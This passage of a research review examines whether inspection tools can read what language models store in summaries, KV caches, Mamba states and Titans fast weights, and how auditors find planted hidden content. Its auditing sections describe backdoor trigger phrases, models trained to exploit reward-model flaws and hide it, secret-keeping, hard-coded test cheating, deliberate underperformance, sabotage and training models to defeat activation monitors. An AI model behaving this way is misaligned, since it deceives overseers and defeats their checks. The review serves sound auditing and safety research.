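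The notes do not show what the agent left out. Zahn and Chana (2026), in *Facts as First-Class Objects*, placed 20 unusual project rules in an 88-turn conversation, such as a limit of 7 retries instead of the usual 3. They then simulated a long project by having the model repeatedly summarise its earlier summary. The model still knew 91% of the rules after one round, 62% after two and 46% after three. It used the usual defaults in place of the lost rules and gave no sign that anything was missing. An inspector would need to compare the last summary with the full conversation to find out which rules had been lost, or that they had ever existed.

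In another test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 compressed 2,000 invented drug measurements from 111,000 characters to about 3,000. It then answered 40% of 20 questions correctly and said it lacked the information for the rest. Compaction clearly loses facts, but the 40% figure is hard to believe, because if that share of the measurements had survived, the summary would have had fewer than four characters for each. The paper also reports that the same model scored 0% at milder compression.

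Even when a memory store is complete, an agent cannot use a fact it fails to find. Zahn and Chana recommend their own design, in which a database holds each fact under an exact key made from its subject and relation. When they phrased questions in unusual ways, 20% of the lookups failed because the wording produced a different key. A search by similarity of meaning did worse on near-identical documents, ranking the right one first only 20% of the time. In both cases, someone inspecting the store would find the fact that the agent had missed.

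Readable notes are only part of an agent's memory, so deleting a line from them does not remove the same information from a KV cache, a recurrent state or fast weights.

### KV caches

A KV cache has separate entries for each token, but they are vectors, so interpreting them requires a probe or a similar tool. The separation does help the model. Zahn and Chana gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 up to 7,000 facts in a single prompt of about 195,000 tokens, and it correctly answered 99 to 100% of questions about single facts. It did equally well on 1,000 facts chosen to be easy to confuse.

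Retrieving one fact is easier than combining two. With a list of 500 facts in its prompt, the model correctly answered only 32% of 19 questions that each required two facts from the list. Its attention layers had access to all the facts, so these errors do not show that the cache had lost any.

An inspector can also misjudge what an entry contains by going by its position, because attention in earlier layers has usually mixed in information from earlier tokens by the time the model computes the key and value. Suppose a user writes "Send the report to Anna" and then cancels the instruction, and the system deletes the cached entries for that sentence. The entries for later tokens remain, and the model computed them while it could still attend to the instruction. The injectivity theorem of Nikolaou and colleagues implies that the activations used to compute those entries almost certainly differ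 from what they would have been without the sentence.

The theorem does not establish whether the difference is large enough to matter. A developer could test this by rebuilding the cache from the edited conversation and comparing the model's responses with the old and new caches. The same test would be useful when one agent passes its cache to another, because the accompanying text may no longer contain everything that influenced the cache.

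### How a recurrent state changes

A recurrent model has no separate entries to delete. Mamba, the best-known recent family of recurrent language models, updates the state h in each layer at every token:

h_t = A_t h_(t−1) + B_t x_t

Here x_t is the layer's input at the current token, A_t determines how much of the old state remains and B_t determines what the layer writes. A third set of numbers, C_t, reads the state to produce the output. Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026), in *Beyond State Capacity*, explain that one quantity, the *gate* Δ_t, controls both forgetting and writing. For a state with a single number, the rule becomes

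h_t = e^(−aΔ_t) h_(t−1) + Δ_t b_t x_t

where a is a positive constant. Let h = 5 and let a, b and x all equal 1. A gate of 0.1 keeps 90% of the old state and gives about 4.6. A gate of 2 keeps only 14% and gives about 2.7, most of it from the new token.

To preserve an item, the model must therefore write it strongly and then keep the gate almost closed for the tokens that follow. Even a gate of 0.01 at each of the next 1,000 tokens would leave less than 0.005% of the original value. Real states contain many numbers, some of which decay much more slowly than others.

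### A random-looking state that contains a table

In *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba*, Koren, Ben-Kish and colleagues (2026) worked out how a small Mamba model stores pairs in its state. In their task, the model reads a list such as "A 6 B 3 C 7" and must answer "3" when it later reads "B". They reduced Mamba to one layer and removed its gates and non-linear functions to make the mechanism easier to analyse.

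In this model, a short convolution first combines each token with the one before it, so when the layer reads "3", it also has "B". The layer compresses both tokens into shorter vectors and adds the pair to the state, as Kohonen's correlation matrix memory does. A version of the model with only the state and the convolution was almost perfect, but it failed completely when the convolution was removed.

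The raw state looks like random noise. To read it, the researchers multiplied it on one side by vectors for every possible value and on the other by vectors for every possible key. This gave a table with a row for each value and a column for each key, and its high entries matched the pairs in the list.

For example, projecting the memory matrix W = [[1, 0], [0.6, 0.8]] from the beginning onto its two keys and two values gives 1 for each correct pair and 0.6 for each incorrect one. A third key, (0, 1), which was never written to the memory, gives 0.8 for the second value. Two dimensions are too few to separate three keys, so the table contains a false entry almost as large as the true ones. The vectors overlap less in a larger state.

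Many sets of pairs can produce the same matrix. This method avoids that problem because the vocabulary limits which keys and values are possible, and the model's weights determine how each is compressed. Training can produce any of many equivalent sets of internal directions, so Koren and colleagues calculated the projection from the trained weights instead of assuming that the model used the directions in their theory. Unlike a probe, the method needs no labelled examples.

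They also derived a formula for the probability that the simplified model answers a single question correctly:

p ≈ Φ(√(ND / (F + N)) − √(2 ln V))

F is the number of facts, V is the vocabulary size, D is the length of the compressed value vectors, and N is the length of the compressed keys. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. With V = 1,024, D = 64 and N = 16, the formula predicts about 97% accuracy for 16 facts and 44% for 64. Recall therefore falls gradually as the pairs interfere with each other, without any particular fact having to drop out of the state.

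The accuracy of a full Mamba layer followed the same kind of curve after the researchers fitted one constant. However, they demonstrated the readable table only in the simplified model. A large language model writes vectors that depend on context, so an inspector has no complete list of possible keys to project onto.

### Reading a language model's state with a lens

*Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (Wang and Reid, 2026) extended the Jacobian lens to the states of full Mamba language models with 1.5 to 2.8 billion parameters. This version also accounts for effects that pass through later states.

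They then tested whether the lens could find a known unspoken step, such as the intermediate result of a calculation. The scores below are for Mamba-2 and range from 0 to 1. A higher score means the right word ranked higher in the best of the 63 layers examined. As a control, the last column combines the residual stream with a state whose numbers the researchers had shuffled.

| Task | Residual stream | State | Both | Residual stream and scrambled state |
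|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-step questions | 0.475 | 0.557 | 0.679 | 0.431 |
| Order of operations | 0.460 | 0.795 | 0.807 | 0.515 |
| Association | 0.058 | 0.237 | 0.231 | 0.117 |
| Correcting typing errors | 0.303 | 0.706 | 0.714 | 0.350 |
| Poetry | 0.029 | 0.101 | 0.114 | 0.092 |

The state did better than the residual stream on all of these tasks and on a sixth, multilingual one. For poetry, though, adding a scrambled state raised the score from 0.029 to 0.092, nearly as much as adding the real one, so most of that gain cannot come from readable content. The score uses the best rank from many layers, so noise may raise it by making the lists more varied, which gives the right word more chances to appear. The evidence is much stronger for arithmetic and typing errors, where the real state did far better than the scrambled one.

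An inspector who reads only the residual stream could miss information that is readable from the model's state. In one example, Mamba-2 had to finish a sentence about what the Space Needle's home state borders to the north, and it correctly gave "Canada". The state lens ranked "Seattle", which does not appear in the prompt, first in layer 28 from the end of "Needle" to the end of the prompt. In the residual stream, "Seattle" fell out of the top 100 in every layer while the model read "its northern border", then returned to first place at the end.

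Another example showed the reverse. The model correctly answered "5" when asked for the number of the month whose birthstone is the emerald. "May" appeared late in the residual stream but never reached the top 100 in the state lens. Because the researchers selected both examples, the examples do not show how often either pattern occurs.

Estimates of how much the state holds depend heavily on the method. When Mamba-1 read lists of 80 words, about 7.5 of the earlier words were among the lens's top five in at least one layer. An earlier measurement that used only some of the layers found 0.3. Another method, which rebuilt the lens output from up to 25 word directions, found 18.7 earlier words in the same model. None of these numbers measures the state's total capacity.

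The same test found only 2.1 earlier words in the residual stream of Pythia, a transformer of similar size. But a transformer keeps earlier words in its KV cache, which the lens did not read. Wang and Reid also tested Nemotron 3.5, a hybrid with both kinds of memory, and acknowledge that their readout of it is incomplete for the same reason.

### A readable state is not always easy to redirect

Wang and Reid also edited the states to test whether the models used what the lens showed. On Mamba-3, shifting the state from one unspoken concept to another changed the answer to match in 19 of 90 trials, compared with 1 of 90 for a control direction. On Mamba-2, a similar edit succeeded in only 1 of 90 trials, although its state was easy to read.

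They then developed a stronger edit that always pushes towards the new concept. Applying it to both the state and the residual stream of Mamba-2 put the new concept among the five most likely next words in 333 of 335 trials, up from 114 with the original swap. On questions that required another step, however, the models often just named the new concept instead of using it to work out the answer. For example, if an edit changes Einstein to Newton and the question is about his first name, a model might answer "Newton" instead of "Isaac".

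An edit can fail even if the model uses its state. These models answered fewer than a third of the original two-step questions correctly, so they may also have lacked the knowledge needed for some of the new answers. Combining edits can also lower the success rate. On Mamba-3, the stronger edit produced the right new answer in 16 of 90 trials when applied to the state alone, but in none when also applied to the residual stream.

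### Which words a decoder can recover

A lens shows which concepts a state contains but not how much of the original text the state preserves. In *Characterizing Mamba's Selective Memory using Auto-Encoders*, Hossain, Logan and colleagues (2025) trained a second Mamba model as a decoder to reconstruct a passage from the first model's final state. They left the first model unchanged and trained a separate decoder for each passage length from 4 to 256 tokens.

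With the smallest model, which has 130 million parameters, the overlap between original and reconstruction fell from 98.6 out of 100 for 4 tokens to 66.6 for 256 tokens. Some content suffered much more than the rest:

- In news text, the decoder omitted 50.8% of numbers and 35.8% of words in the names of organisations. For a model with 1.4 billion parameters, the rates were 22.7% and 12.3%.
- On mathematical passages of 256 tokens, the overlap was 41.6, compared with 69.7 on ordinary web text.
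- Tweets in African American English scored 59.7 at this length, compared with 65.3 for versions in Standard American English. The two were almost equal at 4 tokens.
- For random sequences of 256 number tokens, the overlap was only 0.5.

Hossain and colleagues suggest that Mamba forgets numbers partly because each one is rare in its training data. In their sample, a distinct number occurred 14 times on average, while a determiner such as "the" occurred about 16,000 times.

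But a decoder can also guess common words without using the state. It can fill in "of" in "the United States of America" from its knowledge of English, but it cannot infer a price or a date from grammar. The omission rates therefore depend on both what the state lost and what the decoder could infer. Less predictable passages had more omissions, which could be because the state lost more of their content or because the decoder could guess less of it.

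The decoder may also miss information that is in the state, as the researchers acknowledge. Its errors can also look convincing. In one illustration, it replaced "42" with "57", which a reader without the original would have no reason to doubt. The study is unclear about which part of a passage the model forgets, because the text reports more omissions near the beginning but the figure caption reports the opposite.

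### Why Mamba forgets when it has room

The usual explanation for Mamba's poor recall is that a fixed-size state must eventually run out of space. Yarden and colleagues tested this by naming a person before showing the model a phone book, so that it had to remember only one ten-digit number. Their main model had 8 billion parameters and 56 layers, each with a state of 1,048,576 numbers. Even the entire 150-entry book contained only about 5,000 bits of random digits.

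Even when the researchers told the model beforehand whose number it needed, its accuracy fell as the phone book grew. When they also put the word "target" in front of the right entry, accuracy on long phone books more than doubled. It still declined with length, but much more slowly, so the model apparently had trouble recognising the right entry when it arrived.

To see whether the model had failed to store the answer or failed to retrieve it, they trained linear probes on the state. They replaced the phone numbers with 20 professions, which are easier for a probe to classify. The probes decoded the right profession more accurately, and from earlier layers, when the entry had the label. This suggested that the problem was in storing the answer.

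Intervening on the gates confirmed that they affect recall. Yarden and colleagues ran the model on the same phone book with and without the label and recorded the gate values at the ten digits of the correct number. Copying the values from the labelled run into the unlabelled one raised accuracy almost to the labelled level, and copying them the other way removed the label's benefit. Multiplying the gate values at these digits by a large enough factor made recall nearly perfect, while reducing them brought it close to zero.

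The gates are wrong because the relevant information reaches them too late. Each layer calculates its gate only from its representation of the current token. A probe needed nearly 10 layers to reliably tell from this representation whether an entry was the right one, compared with only one or two when the label was present. The gates took several more layers to reflect the difference, but changing them helped most in the early and middle layers. Those layers had already failed to store the number properly by the time the later gates responded.

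The intervention shows that the state can hold the number, but it is not a practical remedy because the model has to be told which digits matter. The experiments also cover only two Mamba-2 models and an artificial task. Even so, they give an inspector a reason not to blame every missing fact on a full memory, since a model may have had ample space but failed to write the fact strongly enough.

### Fast weights and Titans

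Li, Behrouz and colleagues (2025), in *TNT*, describe how a system updates its fast weights as it reads. For each token, the system produces a key k_t, a value v_t and a query q_t. It measures the error L between the memory's answer to the key and the value it should have given, then changes the memory's weights W to reduce that error:

W_t = W_(t−1) − η_t ∇_W L(f(W_(t−1), k_t), v_t)

Here f is the memory network, ∇_W L is the gradient of the error, and η_t is the step size. The system reads from the memory by computing f(W_t, q_t).

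If the memory is a single matrix and L is half the squared error, each step adds η(v − Wk)kᵀ. Take the two pairs from the beginning, k₁ = (1, 0) with v₁ = (1, 0) and k₂ = (0.6, 0.8) with v₂ = (0, 1). Starting from zero with η = 1, the first step gives [[1, 0], [0, 0]], and the second gives

W = [[0.64, −0.48], [0.6, 0.8]]

The key k₂ now returns exactly (0, 1), but k₁ returns (0.64, 0.6) instead of (1, 0), because storing the second pair damaged the first. Training repeatedly on both pairs would repair this, but a system that reads each token only once cannot do that.

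A perfectly stored pair can still be hard to retrieve, because training reduces the error for keys, but the system later reads the memory with queries. In the example, the query (0, 1) is fairly close to k₂ but returns (−0.48, 0.8), not (0, 1). Li and colleagues identify this mismatch as a general problem and propose first projecting each query onto the directions of keys the memory has already received.

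*Titans*, which Google researchers introduced at the end of 2024, combines such a memory with a transformer. Di Nepi, Siciliano and Silvestri (2025), in *Titans Revisited*, describe its three parts. Attention handles a short chunk of recent text, a neural memory stores information from earlier chunks, and a set of fixed vectors holds general information about the task. The memory changes more when its answer is further from the value being stored, which the designers call surprise. It also forgets old content and carries momentum from one update to the next. In the main version, the system retrieves vectors from the memory and places them beside the current chunk, where attention can use them.

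### Facts that were stored but not recalled

Zahn and Chana ran a small test of Titans with 10, 25 and 50 facts and vectors of 128 numbers. The memory learned all the facts, in the sense that its training error converged. But the system succeeded only 0 to 40% of the time when it had to complete a fact freely, depending on the number of facts, and 45 to 85% of the time when it could choose from a list of answers.

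The gap suggests that the weights contained information that the system did not produce in free recall, just as the activation oracles did better when they could choose from a list. But a low training error shows only that the memory gives the right output for the keys it was trained on. The system may have failed because it later produced different queries, because the facts interfered with one another, or because the rest of the network could not use the retrieved vectors.

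The test is also too small to show how larger versions of Titans behave. Zahn and Chana present it as a comparison with their own database design, describe it only briefly and credit Titans to the wrong researchers. It is a useful example of how storage and recall can differ, but its percentages need independent confirmation.

Di Nepi and colleagues found a related problem in their own version of Titans, which they built because the original researchers had not released their code and had left several details unclear. The memory helped when they trained it together with the rest of the network. On a film recommendation task, for example, it raised a ranking score from 0.34 to 0.44. But when they froze everything else and let the memory keep learning from new text, accuracy changed only in the fourth decimal place after 50 passes through the data, and further training slowly lowered it.

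The memory's weights changed, but this did not improve the system's predictions. Di Nepi and colleagues suggest that the frozen part may have kept producing keys and values that no longer suited the memory, although they did not test this. Limited capacity or interference could also explain the result.

Both tests of Titans measure the system's outputs and do not decode the fast weights. Koren and colleagues' projection would be difficult to apply, because the keys in Titans depend on context and the memory can have several non-linear layers. An inspector could learn more by saving the weights before and after each update. In the single-matrix example, the change from one update is a multiple of (v − Wk)kᵀ, so the inspector could read the direction of the key from it. But according to Li and colleagues, such systems typically process 16 to 64 tokens at a time during training and add their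 updates together. If a system does the same in use, each saved change mixes the keys and values of all the tokens processed together.

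## Can inspection find stored content that is concealed or inactive?

Suppose someone trains a language model to recommend a certain bank whenever a prompt contains the phrase "velvet thermometer". A single neuron can detect the phrase by becoming active only when the two words appear together, just as one could detect the full name "Michael Jordan". On any other text, the neuron outputs 0, so it adds nothing to the residual stream. The rule is always in the weights, but until the phrase appears, the residual stream is the same as it would be without the rule.

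No probe, lens, sparse autoencoder or activation verbalizer can detect the rule from those vectors, because a model without the rule would produce identical ones. If one text in a million contains the phrase, a test set of 10,000 texts has a 99% chance of missing it. A larger test set helps with a rare phrase, but not with a random password that never occurs in ordinary text. Methods that decompose the weights don't solve the problem, because they also rely on sample texts.

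Content can also be active but concealed, as when a model gives hints about a secret word without saying it. To give those hints, the model has to represent the word somehow in its activations, so a reading tool may find it. In real networks, unlike the one-neuron example, a stored rule may also slightly change activations on unrelated texts.

### Why researchers plant content

If a tool finds nothing unusual in an ordinary model, there may be nothing to find or the tool may have missed something, and nobody has a complete list of the model's contents to check against. Researchers therefore train test models to hold content they choose, then measure how often an auditor who does not know the choice discovers it. They can also apply the same tool to the model as it was before this training, to check whether a finding depends on the planted content.

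The auditors may be people or language model agents. With agents, researchers can run the same audit many times with different tools, because an agent can start each run without knowing the answer, unlike a person who has already learned it.

### A model trained to please flawed reward models

Developers often train a chatbot with the help of a *reward model*, a second network that predicts how highly people would rate an answer. If the reward model has flaws, the chatbot may learn to exploit them. Marks and others (2025) deliberately gave a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5 the motive to exploit such flaws. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe the two stages of its training. The model first learned from documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share. These included liking chocolate in recipes and disliking advice to see a doctor.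 Further training taught the model to act on 47 of the preferences and to conceal that it was doing so.

An auditor can notice the chocolate just by talking to the model. It is harder to discover that dozens of odd habits all arise because the model has learned about supposed flaws in reward models and exploits them.

Four human teams audited the model without knowing what the researchers had planted. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of them found the hidden objective. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that earlier successes on this model relied on access to its training data. With that access, an auditor can search for the documents that planted the objective instead of reading it from the network.

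Automated auditors also depended on their sparse autoencoder's training data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the agents in Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the test model, but failed with one whose training text lacked the invented documents. The first autoencoder may therefore have served mainly as a roundabout way to search those documents. Another agent from the same project, designed to hold hundreds of probing conversations in parallel, found 7 of 10 behaviours planted in test models.

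### Auditing agents with and without natural language autoencoders

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether an agent could find the objective without the training data. They trained a natural language autoencoder (NLA) and a sparse autoencoder on generic text that did not include the invented study. An agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 then questioned the test model using different sets of tools. The agent succeeded if its final report established that the model had learned that its habits matched documented flaws in reward models.

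Anthropic's research summary *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that, without access to the training data, agents with an NLA succeeded in 12 to 15% of runs, while agents without one succeeded in less than 3%, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical successful run, the agent first got the model to show one of its habits, such as adding chocolate to a recipe. It then applied the NLA across the answer and found descriptions that mentioned known reward-model biases, most often at the token that marks the start of the assistant's turn.

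The value of the NLA depended on what else the agent could use:

- With only the data from the first training stage, agents did well by searching for terms such as "reward model". The NLA did not help and was almost a distraction.
- With the data from both stages, the NLA raised the success rate. These agents did worse than those with less data, apparently because they expected to find the cause in the later stage and searched there first.
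- The sparse autoencoder did not reliably help in any set-up. It revealed features for individual habits, such as chocolate in recipes, but not for their common cause.

The NLA did not significantly increase the number of habits agents found either. It mainly helped agents connect a habit they had already noticed to the idea of reward-model bias.

The comparison is good evidence that an NLA can help, but the size of the advantage is uncertain. The NLA's starting weights already contained the invented study. The researchers also changed the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from inside the model, which they thought the earlier rules undervalued, and tuned the new rules to match their own judgement of 22 reports. Even with the NLA, at least 85% of runs without training data failed. Anthropic calls the audit a toy model of the real problem.

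### Secrets that a model uses but does not say

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, compared tools on three kinds of secret:

- One group of models gave hints about a secret word. The word itself appeared nowhere in the training data, so the models had to infer it from the hints they learned to write.
- Another model followed an encoded instruction but would not decode it for the user.
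- A third group answered questions as if the user were a woman, or in other versions a man, while denying any knowledge of the user's gender.

The auditor was a small language model that read one conversation and the output of one tool, then guessed the secret. Some tools were *black-box* methods, which use only the audited model's input and output text. For example, the auditor could start the model's answer with "My secret is:" and let it continue. It could also have the model write the user's next message, in case the model had learned to keep secrets only when speaking as the assistant. Other tools, such as the logit lens and sparse autoencoders, used the model's activations.

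When prompts asked for the secret directly, both black-box methods scored above 90% on the encoded instruction and the user's gender. The gender score is less impressive because a random guess is right half the time. The auditor had five guesses at the instruction, and another language model scored the best one for similarity to the real instruction.

Logit lens words and sparse autoencoder features also helped the auditor, but less than the two black-box methods did. The same kind of information from the original models generally did not help, so the useful signal came from fine-tuning. The exception was the encoded instruction, which the original model could already partly decode. Lists of words helped the auditor more than descriptions of sparse autoencoder features did, perhaps because these secrets were simple enough to name in a word or two.

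Almost every method failed to find the secret word when the prompt asked for it directly. Training had strongly suppressed the English word, and the black-box methods worked better when they asked for it in another language. The internal methods instead failed because a model can refuse to answer without retrieving the secret, so the word may be absent from its activations when it refuses.

The result is different when the model needs the word for its task. An earlier paper, *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025), reported that the logit lens showed a clear peak for "smile" around layers 30 to 37 while a model wrote hints about the word without ever saying it. Bersia and Gaintseva likewise found that when the test models had learned to cooperate, an activation oracle trained on the original model could name the secret word in 93% of cases from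 activations recorded during hints. The oracle was less successful with models trained to refuse.

An auditor who simply asks the model for a secret may therefore be looking for it at the worst time. Giving the model a task that requires the secret is better, but such a task is hard to design if the auditor doesn't know what the secret might be.

### Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning

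An auditor can also look for content in a fine-tuned model without knowing what to ask, by running the original and fine-tuned models on the same text and subtracting the original's activations from the fine-tuned model's. Suppose the original model gives (3, 1) for one sentence and (−2, 4) for another, while the fine-tuned model gives (3, 1.2) and (−2, 4.2). The extra 0.2 is hard to notice in the fine-tuned activations alone, but subtraction removes what the models share and leaves (0, 0.2) both times. If the second axis represents the topic of the fine-tuning, the difference reveals that topic even though neither sentence mentions it.

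*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder et al., 2025) showed that differences between a model's activations before and after narrow fine-tuning often contain readable traces of the training, which is important for audits. Sheshadri and colleagues report that an agent that compared these activations inferred the training topic much more accurately than agents that could only prompt the models.

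A model may represent its training topic even on unrelated text because narrow training doesn't penalise this. If every training example concerns gold, a constant bias towards gold helps on all of them. No example covers another subject, so training does little to teach the model when to switch the bias off. This suggests that the trace may partly be a product of narrow, artificial training. In ordinary training on varied text, the same bias would cause errors on most examples.

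Cywiński and colleagues saw this problem in a first draft of their own work, where they trained the secret-word and gender models without unrelated conversations and internal tools did unrealistically well on the secret word. They then added ten unrelated examples for every example that taught the secret, and the scores above come from these later models. The way researchers prepare a model can therefore make a tool look better than it is, though this change doesn't show that all such traces disappear with varied data.

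A probe may also score well on unrelated text because it identifies the model rather than the model's secret. In Bersia and Gaintseva's tests, linear probes identified the secret word almost perfectly, even when the model was discussing something else. But the training and test examples came from the same fine-tuned models, so a probe could learn any peculiarity that distinguished the "leaf" model from the "moon" model. Bersia and Gaintseva also applied the logit lens to the average difference between each fine-tuned model and the original. This recovered the word well when the models were giving hints, but on refusals and unrelated prompts, some results were close to those for shuffled labels.

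### Putting the difference into words

Blasi Núñez and colleagues used NLAs to describe these differences in sentences. They tested four original models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, each with 20 copies trained on different secret words. The prompts, such as requests for a party plan or a trivia quiz, gave no clue to the word.

The secret word appeared most often at tokens before the user's prompt, in the standard system prompt and the chat-format markers. Later tokens cannot affect the activations at these positions, so the activations are the same whatever the user asks. An auditor could therefore often recover the word without a special prompt and before the fine-tuned model generated any text. Fine-tuning had changed how the model processed even this standard opening text, so the secret was not fully inactive there.

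The researchers also counted how often the descriptions for one copy mentioned the secret words of the others. Most words appeared mainly in the descriptions for the right copy. But the NLA descriptions included "book" for nearly every copy, and "song" to a lesser extent, so finding either word is weak evidence that it is the copy's secret. An auditor should compare descriptions across several fine-tuned models before concluding that a repeated word reveals hidden content.

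They then examined three copies of Qwen2.5-7B trained to give harmful advice about finance, medicine or extreme sports. An agent used each method's output to work out what the copy had learned, and the agent's answer was graded from 1 to 5.

| Information available to the agent | Average grade |
|---|---|
| Several simpler readouts of the difference, the method of Minder and others | 3.55 |
| Answers from an activation oracle | 3.18 |
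| Descriptions from an NLA | 2.67 |
| Conversations with both models | 1.80 |

The agent that relied on conversation could send each model at most five prompts, so the test does not show what a more persistent questioner could find. The NLA scored lower because its descriptions usually opened with labels for genres and formats, such as blog articles, and mentioned financial advice only in passing. The agent reading them took the repeated labels for the main finding.

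Further training on differences helped somewhat. Blasi Núñez and colleagues rewarded the NLAs for naming the secret words of six copies, then tested them on copies with different secret words. The share of descriptions that named the right word rose from 9.2% to 35.8% for Qwen2.5-7B, but only from 5.9% to 10.0% for Gemma-3-12B.

Fine-tuning also changed activations three to five times as much on related prompts as on neutral ones. A comparison on neutral text can therefore show that something changed but miss most of the change. In the one-neuron example with "velvet thermometer", it would show nothing, because the difference is zero until the phrase appears.

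### How the method of planting affects the result

Sheshadri and colleagues designed AuditBench, their collection of test models, to show how much such results depend on the test model. They planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, a bias towards Russia's geopolitical interests and hostility to AI regulation. For each behaviour, they trained some models on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and others on 40,000 invented documents about evaluations in which the model had shown the behaviour.

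The researchers also used two methods to train the models not to confess. The weaker one taught them to imitate answers that revealed nothing, and the stronger one also penalised revealing answers. This produced 56 test models. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 could chat with each model and use one additional tool. It ended each audit with ten guesses, and the researchers counted the run as a success if any guess was right.

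| Tool added to ordinary chat | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing plain text, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Continuing a prepared answer, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| The same three methods without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated testing agent | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

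The helper model wrote many varied prompts, which the agent rarely did on its own. In two-thirds of the runs where the agent could ask the model to continue plain text, it never did. Steering the models towards honesty did harm because they often reported faults they did not have, which misled the agent.

The benefit of the five internal tools, including honesty steering, depended on how the researchers trained the model. The next table shows their average success rate minus that of chat alone, in percentage points.

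| Method of planting | Weaker training against confession | Stronger training against confession |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | +6.7 | −3.5 |
| Demonstrations | +0.9 | −3.8 |

Activation oracles and a second kind of steering, based on prompts that elicit confessions, were the strongest internal tools. Each did better than chat alone on 8 of the 14 behaviours. The logit lens and sparse autoencoders gave little benefit for any type of model.

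The best black-box tool also depended on how the behaviour was planted. Asking a model to continue plain text, with a helper, found 87% of behaviours planted through documents under the weaker training and 83% under the stronger. This is unsurprising, since those models learned the behaviour on a very similar task. For models trained on demonstrations with the stronger method, no tool beat chat by more than 2.1 points.

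With one model that was biased against AI regulation, an agent using only chat found the bias in 1 of 16 runs. It succeeded in 8 runs with a sparse autoencoder, 14 with an activation oracle and 15 with each of two black-box methods. The features and descriptions gave the agent a topic to ask about, and its ordinary questions then exposed the bias.

Another behaviour appeared only with users who were researchers at Anthropic, to whom the model gave nothing but positive feedback. None of the internal tools helped. The lens, the sparse autoencoder and the oracle all read activations from 50 general prompts, which probably did not activate the behaviour. But when the agent had the model write the user's messages, the model revealed the trigger by inventing users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent followed this up and found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs for one model and 14 of 16 for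 another.

A low score in AuditBench may also reflect a weakness of the agent rather than the tool. One model cheated on programming tasks by hard-coding the expected test answers. The sparse autoencoder found features in this model for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating.

Access to a model's internals may still be necessary despite the strong results for black-box tools. Sheshadri and colleagues cite an audit by Taylor and others in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests.

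### From planted secrets to ordinary training

Test models with planted content are probably easier to inspect in some ways than ordinary models. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that narrow fine-tuning may concentrate its effects in a small, readable part of the activations. Cywiński and colleagues note that each secret in their models came from a single round of fine-tuning. Content that develops over pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning may be spread more widely.

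Comparing models before and after training also requires a suitable earlier model. If a secret word was added in one short round of fine-tuning, the original model is an almost perfect baseline. But when the model learned something during pretraining, snapshots from before and after differ in everything else it learned in between, so subtracting one from the other cannot isolate that item.

Inspection tools have had some success with content that nobody planted. When early versions of Opus 4.6 replied in Russian, NLA descriptions of them helped researchers find faulty training data. But the researchers had already seen the strange replies, and explaining a known problem is easier than discovering a dormant one.

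In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an automated agent identified all three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of the two harmless ones. The saboteurs were not trained to hide their behaviour, so the result is only weak evidence about models that do hide it. The harmless models are useful for checking for false alarms, but two are too few to estimate the rate. AuditBench cannot measure that rate, because every model in it has a planted behaviour and the agent always submits ten guesses.

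Most of the tests also use models that nobody trained to defeat the tools being tested, but developers can train models so that activation monitors fail. Theoretical work shows that no feasible test can detect certain planted behaviours.

How much a clean audit tells us depends on the audit's success rate on comparable models. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden behaviour, and that the audit never raises a false alarm. Averaged over all tools, AuditBench agents found 22% of the behaviours in the hardest group of models. At that rate, a clean result would lower the chance of a hidden behaviour only from 10% to about 8%. At the 87% rate for the most favourable combination of tool and model, it would lower the chance to about 1.5%. Nobody yet knows which rate is more accurate for content that arises in ordinary training.

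## Can a developer show that something was removed, or was never stored?

A developer may have to prove to a customer, a regulator or a court that a model does not hold a certain text or fact. This is much harder than proving that it does. If a model without access to other files writes out a private 300-word letter that nobody put in the prompt, chance cannot explain the match, so the letter must be in its weights. If the model does not write out the letter, either the letter is absent or a different prompt is needed to produce it.

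Repeated failures to extract a text are evidence only about the search that was run. If 3,000 independent attempts with one prompt all fail, the developer can be about 95% confident that this prompt produces the letter less than once in 1,000 attempts, but a different prompt might produce it every time. The developer also has to check stores outside the weights, since a deleted message can leave traces in a retained KV cache.

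Extracting text from a language model proves that the model stored it only if the prompt did not supply the text and the model could not have worked it out. Morris and colleagues point out that people can coerce a model into producing almost any string, and that a model may give the value of 2¹⁰⁰ by calculating it.

### Extraction as a probability

The usual extraction test takes 100 tokens from a known text, gives the model the first 50 and checks whether it continues with exactly the next 50. Older versions recorded only a yes or a no. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, instead calculate how likely the exact continuation is:

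p = P(t₅₁ | t₁…t₅₀) × P(t₅₂ | t₁…t₅₁) × … × P(t₁₀₀ | t₁…t₉₉)

Each factor is the probability the model gives to the true next token, given all the true tokens before it. Researchers can get all 50 probabilities by running the model once on the real passage, without generating any text.

If every factor is 0.98, p = 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36, so the model reproduces the passage in about 36% of attempts. If every factor is 0.90, p falls to about 0.5%. At 0.5, which would still be a good prediction for a token of ordinary prose, p is about 1 in 10¹⁵. Sampling can therefore reproduce the passage in a practical number of attempts only if the model assigns unusually high probability to nearly every token.

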